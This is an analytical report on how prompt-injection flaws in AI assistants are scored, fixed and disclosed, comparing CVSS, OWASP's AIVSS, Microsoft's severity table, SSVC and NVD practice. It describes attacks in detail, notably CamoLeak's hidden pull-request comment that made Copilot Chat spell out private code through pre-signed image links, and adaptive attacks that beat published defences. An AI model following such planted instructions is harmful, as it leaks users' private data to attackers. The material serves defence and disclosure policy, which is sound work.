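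Different kinds of attack can still get the same score. Every path to leaked records has the same impact, so a prompt injection and a stolen login key get identical scores if their exploitability ratings match. Adding another way in can also lower a path's score, because the model-following step takes its attack complexity from the majority of the ways in, and a tie counts as High. Suppose email is the only way in and has low complexity. If the analyst adds a more difficult route, such as intercepting network traffic, the tie lowers the path's score from 7.5 to 5.9. The score should not fall, because the hostile email works as well as before.

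### OWASP's AIVSS

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for the agent's capabilities. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. This appears to be the current version, although *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) projected version 1.0 for 2026.

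OWASP gives this formula:

```
Uplift = (10 - CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The uplift is a fraction of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. An analyst scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

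The table shows how two careful analysts might rate the office assistant. Both know that it remembers only the current session, works alone and cannot change its own settings.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without approval | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 | 1 |
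| Context | Uses broad information about its surroundings to decide what to do | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Changes roles or crosses between customers' systems | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
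| Self-modification | Can change its tools, control flow or code | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7.0 | 4.5 |

With a CVSS score of 7.1 and a proof of concept, the results are:

- Analyst A: 7.1 + (2.9 × 0.70 × 0.97) = 9.07, which rounds to 9.1, or "critical".
- Analyst B: 7.1 + (2.9 × 0.45 × 0.97) = 8.37, which rounds to 8.4, or "high".

If analyst B also counts the assistant's email filter as a partial mitigation, the score falls to 6.9, or "medium". The two analysts can differ by two severity levels even though they agree about the attack and its CVSS score.

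AIVSS does record whether the assistant can send email without approval and whether anyone can trace its decisions afterwards. Both facts matter in this case, and CVSS has no metric for either. OWASP also advises companies to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on a patch when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. This is good advice for prompt injection, which often has no complete patch.

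Following that advice doesn't lower the score much by itself, though. If the company requires approval for every email, the assistant's autonomy falls from 1 to 0, but analyst A's score falls only from 9.1 to 8.8, assuming the CVSS score stays the same. If the analyst also counts the approval step as a strong mitigation, the score falls to 5.9. Most of the reduction therefore depends on one judgement about how effective the defence is. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a provisional value that the project's contributors agreed on and that still needs testing against real deployments.

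The analyst may also count the same fact twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent can run code and reach internal systems, so the CVSS rating for every kind of harm is High. The agent then gets a full point for its tools because of that same access.

#### Does AIVSS separate flaws better?

AIVSS, OWASP's severity scoring method for AI, separates flaws less well than CVSS does on OWASP's own examples. OWASP scored ten hypothetical flaws, one for each of the project's main risks. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover every level from low to critical, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. OWASP tells analysts to treat scores within the same level as equivalent, so a company with all ten flaws would treat the seven critical ones as equally urgent.

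The formula makes this hard to avoid. For an agent with analyst A's total of 7.0, the score before mitigation is 0.321 × CVSS + 6.79. Two flaws in that agent would rank in the same order as under CVSS, but the gap between their scores would be about a third as large. Taken literally, the formula would give a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 a score of 6.8.

OWASP intends AIVSS to change how flaws in different agents rank against each other. This could be valuable, because a modest flaw in an agent that controls a water plant may deserve attention before a worse one in a chatbot. But the added points have to be reliable, and one of the examples shows how easily they can go wrong.

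In that example, an attacker uses prompt injection over a long period to make an assistant give inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. AIVSS gives it a full point for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But under the project's rubric, an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets half a point. That would lower the AIVSS score to 6.7 and the severity from high to medium. If the people who designed the method can depart from their own rubric, other analysts probably will too.

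### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft avoids a formula. Its classification, which it introduced in August 2023, puts AI flaws into three categories:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response without changing the model. Prompt injection belongs here.

- Model manipulation interferes with training, for example by adding poisoned data. Microsoft rates it critical if the model makes decisions about other users or shows them content, and low if only the attacker sees the result.

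- Inferential information disclosure means that someone uses a model's responses to work out its training data, its weights or another user's input. The rating depends mainly on how confidential that information is.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* calls an injection that substantially changes the model's behaviour "command injection", partly because the command could be in an image.

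A later version of the table uses the term "prompt injection" and defines it by a specific security impact. It has three outcomes:

- If an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, without any user interaction, the flaw is critical.

- If the same attack needs some user interaction, such as one or more clicks, the flaw is important, which is one level lower.

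- If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

The hostile email is clearly a security flaw under this table, because the stranger gets the employee's files. An analyst doesn't need to decide whether the model is a separate security authority or how to rate an attack that works one time in ten, but still has to decide whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. The employee clicks on nothing the attacker sent, so the reference to clicks suggests that the request might not count, in which case the flaw is critical.

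Microsoft's general severity scale would rate this lower, because it reserves "critical" for flaws that could let an attacker run code without user interaction and rates the compromise of user data as "important". The AI table rates silent data theft higher, which suits an assistant that can read an entire mailbox.

The table also settles some disputes with fixed rules. For example, getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope, however confidential the prompt may be. Researchers can know this before they send a report, although a company that keeps commercial secrets in its prompts may object to the rule.

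Output manipulation is harder to rate. Suppose the hostile email makes the assistant put the wrong bank account number in an invoice summary, and the employee pays the attacker. Under the 2023 explanation, a manipulated response was more serious if the product showed it to another user. In the later table, the same attack looks like a content issue unless the analyst decides it had another security impact. CVSS handles this better because an analyst can record the false number as a loss of integrity.

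The table is also coarse, giving a prompt injection the same severity whether it exposes a lunch menu or a merger agreement. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but gives no scale for it. One company's security team can work this way because it can discuss difficult cases and remember its past decisions. Hundreds of CNAs would find it harder to apply the table consistently.

### A decision tree instead of a score

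Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) starts from what the person reading the report has to decide. A supplier needs to know how soon to develop a fix, and a customer needs to know how soon to install it, so they use different trees. The supplier's tree, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe it, has four main questions:

1. Is there no known exploit, a proof of concept or active exploitation?

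2. How useful is the flaw to an attacker? This depends on whether he can automate the attack and how valuable the information is that he can reach.

3. Is the technical impact partial or total?

4. Is the effect on public safety minimal or significant?

The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the work, schedule it, do it outside the normal release cycle or do it immediately.

CISA uses a version for organisations that have to respond to flaws in the software they use. CISA attaches three values to many CVE records: the state of exploitation, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and the technical impact. The organisation then considers how much its own work and the public's well-being depend on the product. CISA's decision tree leads to one of four outcomes: "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act". "Track" means normal update times are enough, and "Act" means the organisation's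 leaders should get involved and deal with the flaw as soon as possible.

For the hostile email, the first value is easy to assign because the researcher has a proof of concept. Automation fits this case better than CVSS's attack complexity does, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of employees. But an analyst could object that the attack isn't fully automatic if it has to wait for each employee to use her assistant.

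Technical impact is the hardest value to choose. The stranger can take the files that the assistant can reach but doesn't control the company's email system, which points to "partial". An analyst who treats the assistant as the affected system could say that the stranger controls everything it does and choose "total".

These choices can greatly change the action. In the ratings by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, two jailbreaks have the same values for exploitation and usefulness to an attacker. The one with partial technical impact and minimal public-safety impact is rated "scheduled", while the one with total technical impact and significant public-safety impact is rated "immediate". If a vendor's analysts disagreed in the same way about the hostile email, the vendor could either fix the flaw next month or call people in at the weekend.

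SSVC does make that disagreement easy to see. A reader can find the answer that led to the urgent result and challenge it, which is harder when the disagreement is between scores of 6.9 and 9.1. SSVC also lets a hospital and a small shop respond differently to the same flaw without changing a published score.

Hosted assistants fit less well, because a customer tree about when to install a patch is of little use if the vendor repairs its own servers. The customer may instead have to decide whether to disconnect the assistant from its legal files until the repair is done. A tree for AI products could include that option. OWASP may eventually provide one, since it is working on an SSVC method for agents that would be used alongside AIVSS.

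### Do different analysts agree?

None of these sources shows that severity methods designed for AI do better. OWASP supplies worked examples and Microsoft supplies definitions, but neither reports a test comparing independent analysts' ratings of the same AI flaws. Such a test would be inexpensive. Ten analysts could independently score twenty published CVE records under both CVSS and AIVSS to see which method produces more agreement.

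The closest thing to a test is a check that Mansour Bahar and Wazan ran on their AI raters, using nine conventional vulnerabilities that people had already rated. The AI raters' combined CVSS vector matched the existing one in seven cases, but their SSVC values matched completely in only one.

The researchers attributed the differences mainly to changes over time, such as attackers no longer exploiting an old flaw. That could explain two of the eight SSVC mismatches. The other six concern the flaw's usefulness to an attacker, its technical impact or its effect on public safety, which should change much less. The results don't show that CVSS is more reliable, because CVSS vectors for old flaws are widely available online and the AI systems may have reproduced them from their training data.

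Their disagreements about the attacks on language models are more informative, because human analysts could easily have the same ones. GPT-4o rated one jailbreak as having no proof of concept because its code was not public, while the other two systems accepted the published description as detailed enough. Llama rated user interaction as Required because the attacker had to interact with the model, until the researchers explained that the metric refers to people other than the attacker. Better instructions can correct Llama's mistake, but the disagreement over proof of concept comes from a gap in the definition, which would also affect the rating of the hostile email under both SSVC and AIVSS.

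### Keeping CVSS and adding to it

CVSS has the advantage of already being widely used. Scanners read its scores from CVE records, and many companies set deadlines for fixing flaws above a given score. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose it for their healthcare model because it is widely adopted and tied to data about real vulnerabilities. Methods such as DREAD are easier to apply, but they lack standard scoring and seldom refer to specific CVE records.

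A company also has to compare AI flaws with its other flaws. If the hostile email has an AIVSS score of 9.1 and a flaw in the company's web server has a CVSS score of 8.8, the numbers don't show which to fix first. OWASP says the two scores are not directly comparable, but AIVSS uses the same 0 to 10 scale and severity levels as CVSS. Someone who pasted AIVSS scores into a spreadsheet of CVSS scores would probably move most AI flaws to the top by accident.

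AIVSS cannot replace CVSS, because its calculation starts from a CVSS score. Any disagreement about user interaction or confidentiality carries over into the new score, and the ten factors add further disagreement. If Analyst A started from 8.7, she would give the hostile email 9.6 instead of 9.1.

For now, it is better to publish the CVSS score with its vector and add the most useful AI-specific facts in words. The factors in AIVSS make a good checklist for this, as long as nobody adds them up into a score. For the hostile email, the vendor could write that the assistant can send files to any address without approval, keeps no memory between sessions and logs each message it sends. A customer could use that to decide what to switch off, and two analysts would have much less to disagree about. The same description could include Microsoft's distinction between stealing data and influencing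 output, and SSVC could help each company decide how quickly to act.

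## When is a prompt injection fixed, and what must the vendor publish?

A prompt injection is fixed when planted text can no longer cause the harm, whatever the model does. A vendor can do this by removing something the attack needs, such as the ability to load outside images. Many repairs instead make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, so the attack still works some of the time. Both are worth doing, but customers need to know which kind they have, and the CVE rules don't require the vendor to tell them.

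### How GitHub closed CamoLeak

CamoLeak was a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code on the GitHub website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how one of the company's researchers found it in June 2025. The researcher put instructions for Copilot in an invisible comment, which GitHub allows in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, those instructions entered the prompt. Copilot could read any private code that this user could read.

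The researcher still needed a way to send the code out. GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's own domains. If someone puts an outside image in a document, GitHub rewrites the image's address to go through a proxy called Camo and adds a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. Copilot therefore couldn't create a working image address containing stolen text.

The researcher got around this by having GitHub sign one address in advance for each letter and symbol. Each address led to an invisible image on the researcher's server. The researcher used the hidden comment to tell Copilot to spell out private text as a row of these images. The victim's browser loaded them in order, and the researcher could read the text from the order of the requests. In a demonstration, this leaked the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project.

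By 14 August, GitHub had disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. It also blocked the use of Camo to leak data, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. This repair doesn't depend on the model, because the chat window would not display the images even if Copilot followed instructions in a hidden comment and wrote out a row of them. A tester can check this almost as easily as the Django repair.

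In 2024, GitHub used a weaker fix for a similar leak in Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code. Willison reported that it blocked images from untrusted domains. This works only if every trusted domain is safe. Camo was on a trusted domain but fetched images from the attacker's server, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. A chat window that loads no images doesn't depend on a list of trusted domains.

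Even the 2025 repair closed only one path. Legit Security had also shown that a hidden comment could make Copilot recommend a malicious software package, or put private code into a link that leaked the code when the user clicked it. Disabling images stops neither attack, and Legit Security reports no separate repair for them. GitHub could fairly say it had fixed the silent leak through images, which is a narrower claim than saying it had fixed the prompt injection.

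### Why training and filters leave some risk

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 why prompt injection is so difficult to fix completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. In his view, training, markers around outside text and attack detection all try to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that doesn't have one.

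David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He says a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

He mainly recommends using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An office assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't search the employee's files. This would stop the theft, but the assistant also couldn't use those files to draft a reply to a genuine customer.

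Microsoft uses both probabilistic and deterministic repairs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists hardened system prompts; spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart; and the Prompt Shields detection tools. These lower the probability of an attack. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls how information may flow through an agent and is meant to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically.

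The NCSC argument is about models, so vendors may still be able to fix a prompt injection in a product. GitHub, for example, fully closed one path by disabling images. But a vendor that has only added a filter should avoid the word "fixed", because anyone who gets past the filter can still use the path.

### Defences that worked until someone attacked them properly

Vendors can easily overestimate a fix that only makes an attack less likely to succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

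The main difference was that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, while the original tests often used a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. In one method, a program proposed hostile texts, scored how well they worked, altered the best ones and tried again. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

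The results were poor for several kinds of defence:

- Spotlighting, and a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on fixed attacks. The adaptive attack reached 96%.

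- Three of the four filters failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

- MELON runs a task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with it.

These figures don't predict how often attackers will succeed against a commercial assistant. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, gave the attack program the filters' confidence scores and tested each defence by itself on research benchmarks. They also say filters are still useful because they block less sophisticated attacks. But the study is good evidence that resending the original hostile email is not enough to test a repair. The tester needs to know what the vendor changed and try to get around it.

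### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. The table shows some rates that companies have published or outside firms have measured.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% in 200 |
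| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% by the 200th |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test, indirect attacks | 0.21% per query | Not given |

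The company Gray Swan tests how well AI systems resist attacks. Its figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* by the security technologist Schneier (2026). He thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

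The figure for Astra follows from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that the defence succeeded on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

Part of the gain may come from a better training method. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for new attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that in earlier machine learning research, only training that optimises attacks during the training itself produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's internal test also comes from GPT-Red, so the 0.21% may not apply to attackers with different methods. Gray Swan's external tests are a useful check on this.

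The figures also depend heavily on the product around the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. In a separate test of Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic found an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A customer who knows only the model's name cannot tell which of these rates applies to the product.

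### What can a clean test prove?

Suppose a vendor tests its office assistant with hostile emails before and after retraining the model. The assistant sends out private files in 12 of 200 attempts before the retraining and in none of 200 afterwards.

```
Before: 12 / 200 = 6%     95% interval: about 3.5% to 10%
After:   0 / 200 = 0%     95% upper bound: 1 - 0.05^(1/200), about 1.5%

Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at a rate of 1.5%:
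1 - (1 - 0.015)^100, or about 78%
```

The upper bound is the highest success rate that is still reasonably possible after the clean test. If the true rate were 1.5%, an attacker would still fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the bound.

The change clearly helped, since the highest plausible rate afterwards is below the lowest plausible rate before. But the vendor hasn't shown that the attack no longer works. In the worst case that the test can't rule out, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 78% chance of stealing something, though the real chance may be much lower. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The attacker's chance over 100 emails would then be at most about 10%.

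The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is probably wrong. If the attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, a success rate of 4.7% would have grown to 99% over 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Some attacks probably work often while others hardly work at all, so repeated attempts add less than the calculation predicts.

On the other hand, the 1.5% applies only to emails like those the vendor tested. If the vendor retested with the old emails and the attacker writes new ones, the rate could be far higher, as it was for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. A vendor can't assume these two errors cancel out.

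Real results have the same limits. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of those situations. The result is impressive, but a company with thousands of employees would still want other protection.

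If ordinary code blocks a file from being sent until the employee approves it, the vendor has to look for other ways to reach the sending function, as a security team would with conventional software. It doesn't need to estimate how often the model follows injected instructions.

### Incomplete fixes and the CVE record

Suppose the vendor retrains its model and marks the CVE record as fixed, but a month later a researcher steals files with a reworded email. Under rule 4.2.8 of the CVE Program, a CNA may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. It may assign a new ID or use an existing one, but the rule gives no criteria for choosing.

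The existing ID is usually better when the reworded email uses the same tools to cause the same leak, because the vendor never removed the path. A new ID for each wording would produce many records of one problem. If the CNA keeps the existing ID, it should correct the record so that it no longer describes the flaw as fixed.

A new ID makes more sense if the attacker uses a path that the first fix did not cover, such as a clickable link after the vendor has disabled images. It is also more useful when customers have to install a second update, because a scanner that has marked the first ID as resolved might not alert them again.

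The rules on record content do little to help customers judge a repair. Besides the product, the type or cause, a description and a public reference, a CNA should include enough detail to distinguish the vulnerability from similar ones. It can identify the affected product by dates as well as version numbers, which suits hosted services. The rules recommend, but don't require, that it identify fixed versions. The public reference must exist by the time the record appears and contain information about the specific vulnerability. The rules don't require a severity score, a success rate or an explanation of how the repair works.

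A record can therefore be very short. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's data for CVE-2026-50519, a flaw in Copilot Chat with a score of 6.5. The data includes a full CVSS vector and indicates that an official fix exists. The one-sentence description mentions an insecure default that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't identify the default setting, the information at risk or what the user has to do, and readers can't tell whether the attack involved prompt injection.

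Disclosures can also omit important dates. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, includes coverage of CamoLeak from 8 October, almost eight weeks after the repair. A company that wanted to search its old pull requests for hidden comments would need to know when Copilot Chat became vulnerable, but Legit Security gives only the month of discovery and the date of the repair.

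### An advisory that others can score

An outside analyst needs eight facts to score a prompt injection and judge the fix. The table gives these facts for the hostile email, using an invented vendor and the test results from the earlier example.

| Fact | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Promise broken | The assistant never sends a file outside the company unless the user approves the file and the recipient. |
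| Model, configuration and dates | Hosted office assistant, model build 14, standard settings. Vulnerable from 2 March to 9 June 2026. |
| Data and tools within reach | All email and files that the employee can open. The assistant can send attachments to any address. |
| Default permissions | Automatic sending was on by default and needed no approval. |
| User action needed | The employee asks for a summary of her inbox. She doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. |
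| Trials and success rate | 12 of 200 attempts succeeded on build 14. None of 200 succeeded on build 15, after testers who knew about the retraining rewrote the emails. |
| Type of repair | On 2 June, retraining made the attack less likely. On 9 June, a check in the mail program blocked all outside attachments until the user approved them. |
| Remaining risk | A hostile email can still distort a summary, and a user may approve a misleading request. Customers should check attachments sent between 2 March and 9 June. |

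A CNA can use the advisory's entry for the promise to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. The entries for data, permissions and user action settle most of the CVSS ratings that analysts disputed in EchoLeak. If the harm is rated as the NVD rated it and user interaction is rated Required, the CVSS 3.1 score is 6.5 with low attack complexity or 5.3 with high, as it would be for EchoLeak. Analysts can still disagree about complexity, but the advisory gives the success rate, so readers can see what the disagreement is about.

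The safer repair date for a customer searching for stolen files is 9 June, because the assistant could still send files without approval until then. A vendor that wanted to look quick might give 2 June, when it retrained the model, but 200 failed attack attempts could not rule out a success rate of 1.5%.

Sometimes an advisory has to say that there is no fix. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor will not release a solution. The vendor does not consider the problem a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. Customers may disagree, but they know that they have to rely on that feature and be careful about which projects they trust.

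### Proposals for AI flaw reports

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes reporting a broader range of AI failures than CVE covers, including bias. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. Vendors would state the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it is known to fail.

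A user's report would identify the vendor and system, describe the flaw, explain how it contradicts the model card and include sample inputs with the resulting outputs. The vendor would first check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. If it rejected the report, the user could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data without publishing it.

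Like the promise in the model advisory, the extended model card gives both sides something to measure the behaviour against. It also has the same weakness, since a vendor can exclude most complaints by writing a narrow card. As a partial answer, Cattell and colleagues propose that if enough people use a general-purpose model for something the vendor didn't list, that use should become part of the scope.

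The proposed report is less suitable for scoring a security flaw. Its template has a place for samples of bad output, but no specific place for the tools the model could use, the model's default permissions or the type of repair. Two assistants might produce the same sentence in response to the same hostile email when only one of them can send out files, so the scorer needs to know whether the reported assistant can.

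Cattell and colleagues also want the system to keep the evidence for each accepted report and run it again periodically. This would suit hosted assistants well, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model may return in the next. If an old attack works again, the vendor knows that the repair has failed, but if it doesn't, the vendor learns little about new attacks, because Nasr and colleagues found fixed tests misleading. A vendor should run the stored attacks after every model change and, less often, perhaps before a major release, pay people to invent new ones.

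### Cost, help to attackers and weekly changes

The large AI companies have a weak case for objecting that this testing costs too much, because they already do similar work. Anthropic's browser tests used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each of four models. Companies differ more in what they publish than in what they can afford. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection tests for four types of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes results that OpenAI later added to an existing system card, which show higher success rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content than when users typed them.

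The objection is stronger for a volunteer who maintains a small coding tool. They could leave out the success rate and publish the other seven facts, most of which take a few minutes to write. If the repair is a check in ordinary code, the success rate adds little. Trials matter most when a vendor wants customers to rely on training or a filter.

Vendors might also worry that publishing would help attackers. Nasr and colleagues considered this risk and decided that not publishing would be more dangerous, because developers would keep using defences that only appear to work. That argument is convincing for test methods and results, but a vendor doesn't have to publish a working hostile email. The model advisory includes no wording an attacker could copy. The CVE rules also let a CNA share extra information under restricted access, so the CNA could give the exact text to other vendors and trusted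 testers.

How much detail a vendor should publish depends on the fix. Once GitHub had disabled images, an attacker gained little from learning how CamoLeak had used them against Copilot Chat. If a vendor has only retrained its model, a published attack email might still work after small changes, so the vendor has good reason to withhold it. Publishing the success rate also helps attackers, since one who reads that one email in a hundred works will know to send several hundred. But a determined attacker can measure the rate without the vendor's help, and customers need it more, to decide whether to leave automatic sending on.

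The most difficult objection is that models may change every week. A success rate measured in March could be wrong by April, and customers may not see any version number. OpenAI, for example, warns in its system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

A vendor could address this by updating its advisory the way OpenAI updated the same card. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added dated changes on three days, including corrected test results and information about new products. The advisory could list a date and a model build beside each result. The CVE rules support this, since CNAs should update a record when important information changes, though they should also consider the effort of updating and the value of the new information.

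A vendor would therefore not need to update the record every week. It could run the stored attacks automatically after each model change and publish an update only if an old attack worked again, the success rate rose above the published range, or someone removed a safeguard. The vendor would have less to maintain if it removed the attack path. An approval check in the mail program works the same way after the model changes, though the vendor still has to test that the check is there.

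## What can the National Vulnerability Database do with these records?

NVD analysts can add little to these records beyond what the vendor has already made public, because they don't test flaws and have no access to the product. They could read the source code, the patch and an exploit for the Django flaw, but for a flaw in a hosted assistant they may have only a two-line description from the vendor. In April 2026, NIST also stopped trying to enrich every record and stopped routinely giving a second severity score, so customers are now more likely to get only what the vendor wrote.

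### Scoring a two-line advisory

According to the NVD, an analyst first reads the pages linked from a record and searches the internet for other relevant information. The analyst then assigns a weakness type, product names and, where needed, a severity score, and another experienced team member checks the work. The analyst chooses the weakness type from a subset of CWE that represents the usual distribution of flaws. This subset probably favours broad types such as CWE-74 over newer ones such as CWE-1427.

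According to NIST's *General Information* (2022), the NVD does not actively test vulnerabilities and relies on vendors, researchers and coordinators for information about them. Testing a hosted assistant would be difficult anyway, because an analyst cannot download the vulnerable version and the vendor has usually replaced it by the time she reads the advisory.

Suppose a vendor writes only that an attacker could disclose information through its office assistant, and that it has fixed the problem. The analyst can infer that the attack came over a network. She cannot tell whether the attacker needed an account, whether a user had to act or how much leaked. If she counts only a loss of confidentiality, the mildest and harshest CVSS 3.1 ratings that fit those two lines are far apart:

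```
Mildest:   AV:N/AC:H/PR:H/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N
           1.412 + 0.515 = 1.927, which rounds up to 2.0

Harshest:  AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N
           1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6
```

When information is missing, unclear or in conflict, the NVD's policy is to represent the worst case, according to NIST's *General FAQs*. The analyst would therefore choose 8.6. This avoids understating a serious leak, but it gives a leaked meeting title the same score as a leaked merger agreement if the vendor describes both equally poorly.

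Analysts do not seem to apply the policy mechanically. They scored EchoLeak at 7.5, although Microsoft had rated the harm as more severe and scored it at 9.3. The analysts may have considered the public description clear enough to determine the score.

Scorers can disagree even when they have more information. In the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), evaluators scored vulnerabilities independently and got consistent results only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts receive several months of training and that someone double-checks every score. NVD analysts therefore probably agree more often than that, but their training doesn't give them facts that the vendor left out.

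### What NIST changed on 15 April 2026

Until then, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE record. NIST (2026) explained that this was no longer possible, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST made four changes:

- It gives priority to three groups: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in critical software. Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment.

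- It moved the backlog of unenriched records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It may return to them as resources allow. NIST gave no total, but the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General counted more than 27,000 unprocessed vulnerabilities at the end of 2025.

- It no longer routinely scores a flaw that the CNA has already scored.

- It reanalyses a record that changes after enrichment only if it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment data.

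Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, a separate score or a new analysis. An analyst may also add a score without a request after noticing that the existing one does not follow CVSS guidelines or lacks public support.

The third change matters most for prompt injection. If Microsoft had published EchoLeak a year later, customers might have seen only the 9.3 score and had less reason to suspect that a lower one was defensible. The change also weakens vendors' incentive to write clear advisories. When the NVD scored everything, a vendor with a vague advisory risked a worst-case score from NIST. Now a vendor can publish that advisory with its own low score, which will usually remain unless someone challenges it.

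The Inspector General's office made a reasonable case for dropping the second score. By August 2025, nearly 80% of CVE Program participants supplied scores, and a vendor may have evidence that NVD analysts cannot see. The office estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years by scoring less. For an AI assistant, though, that private evidence also makes the vendor's score hard for others to check.

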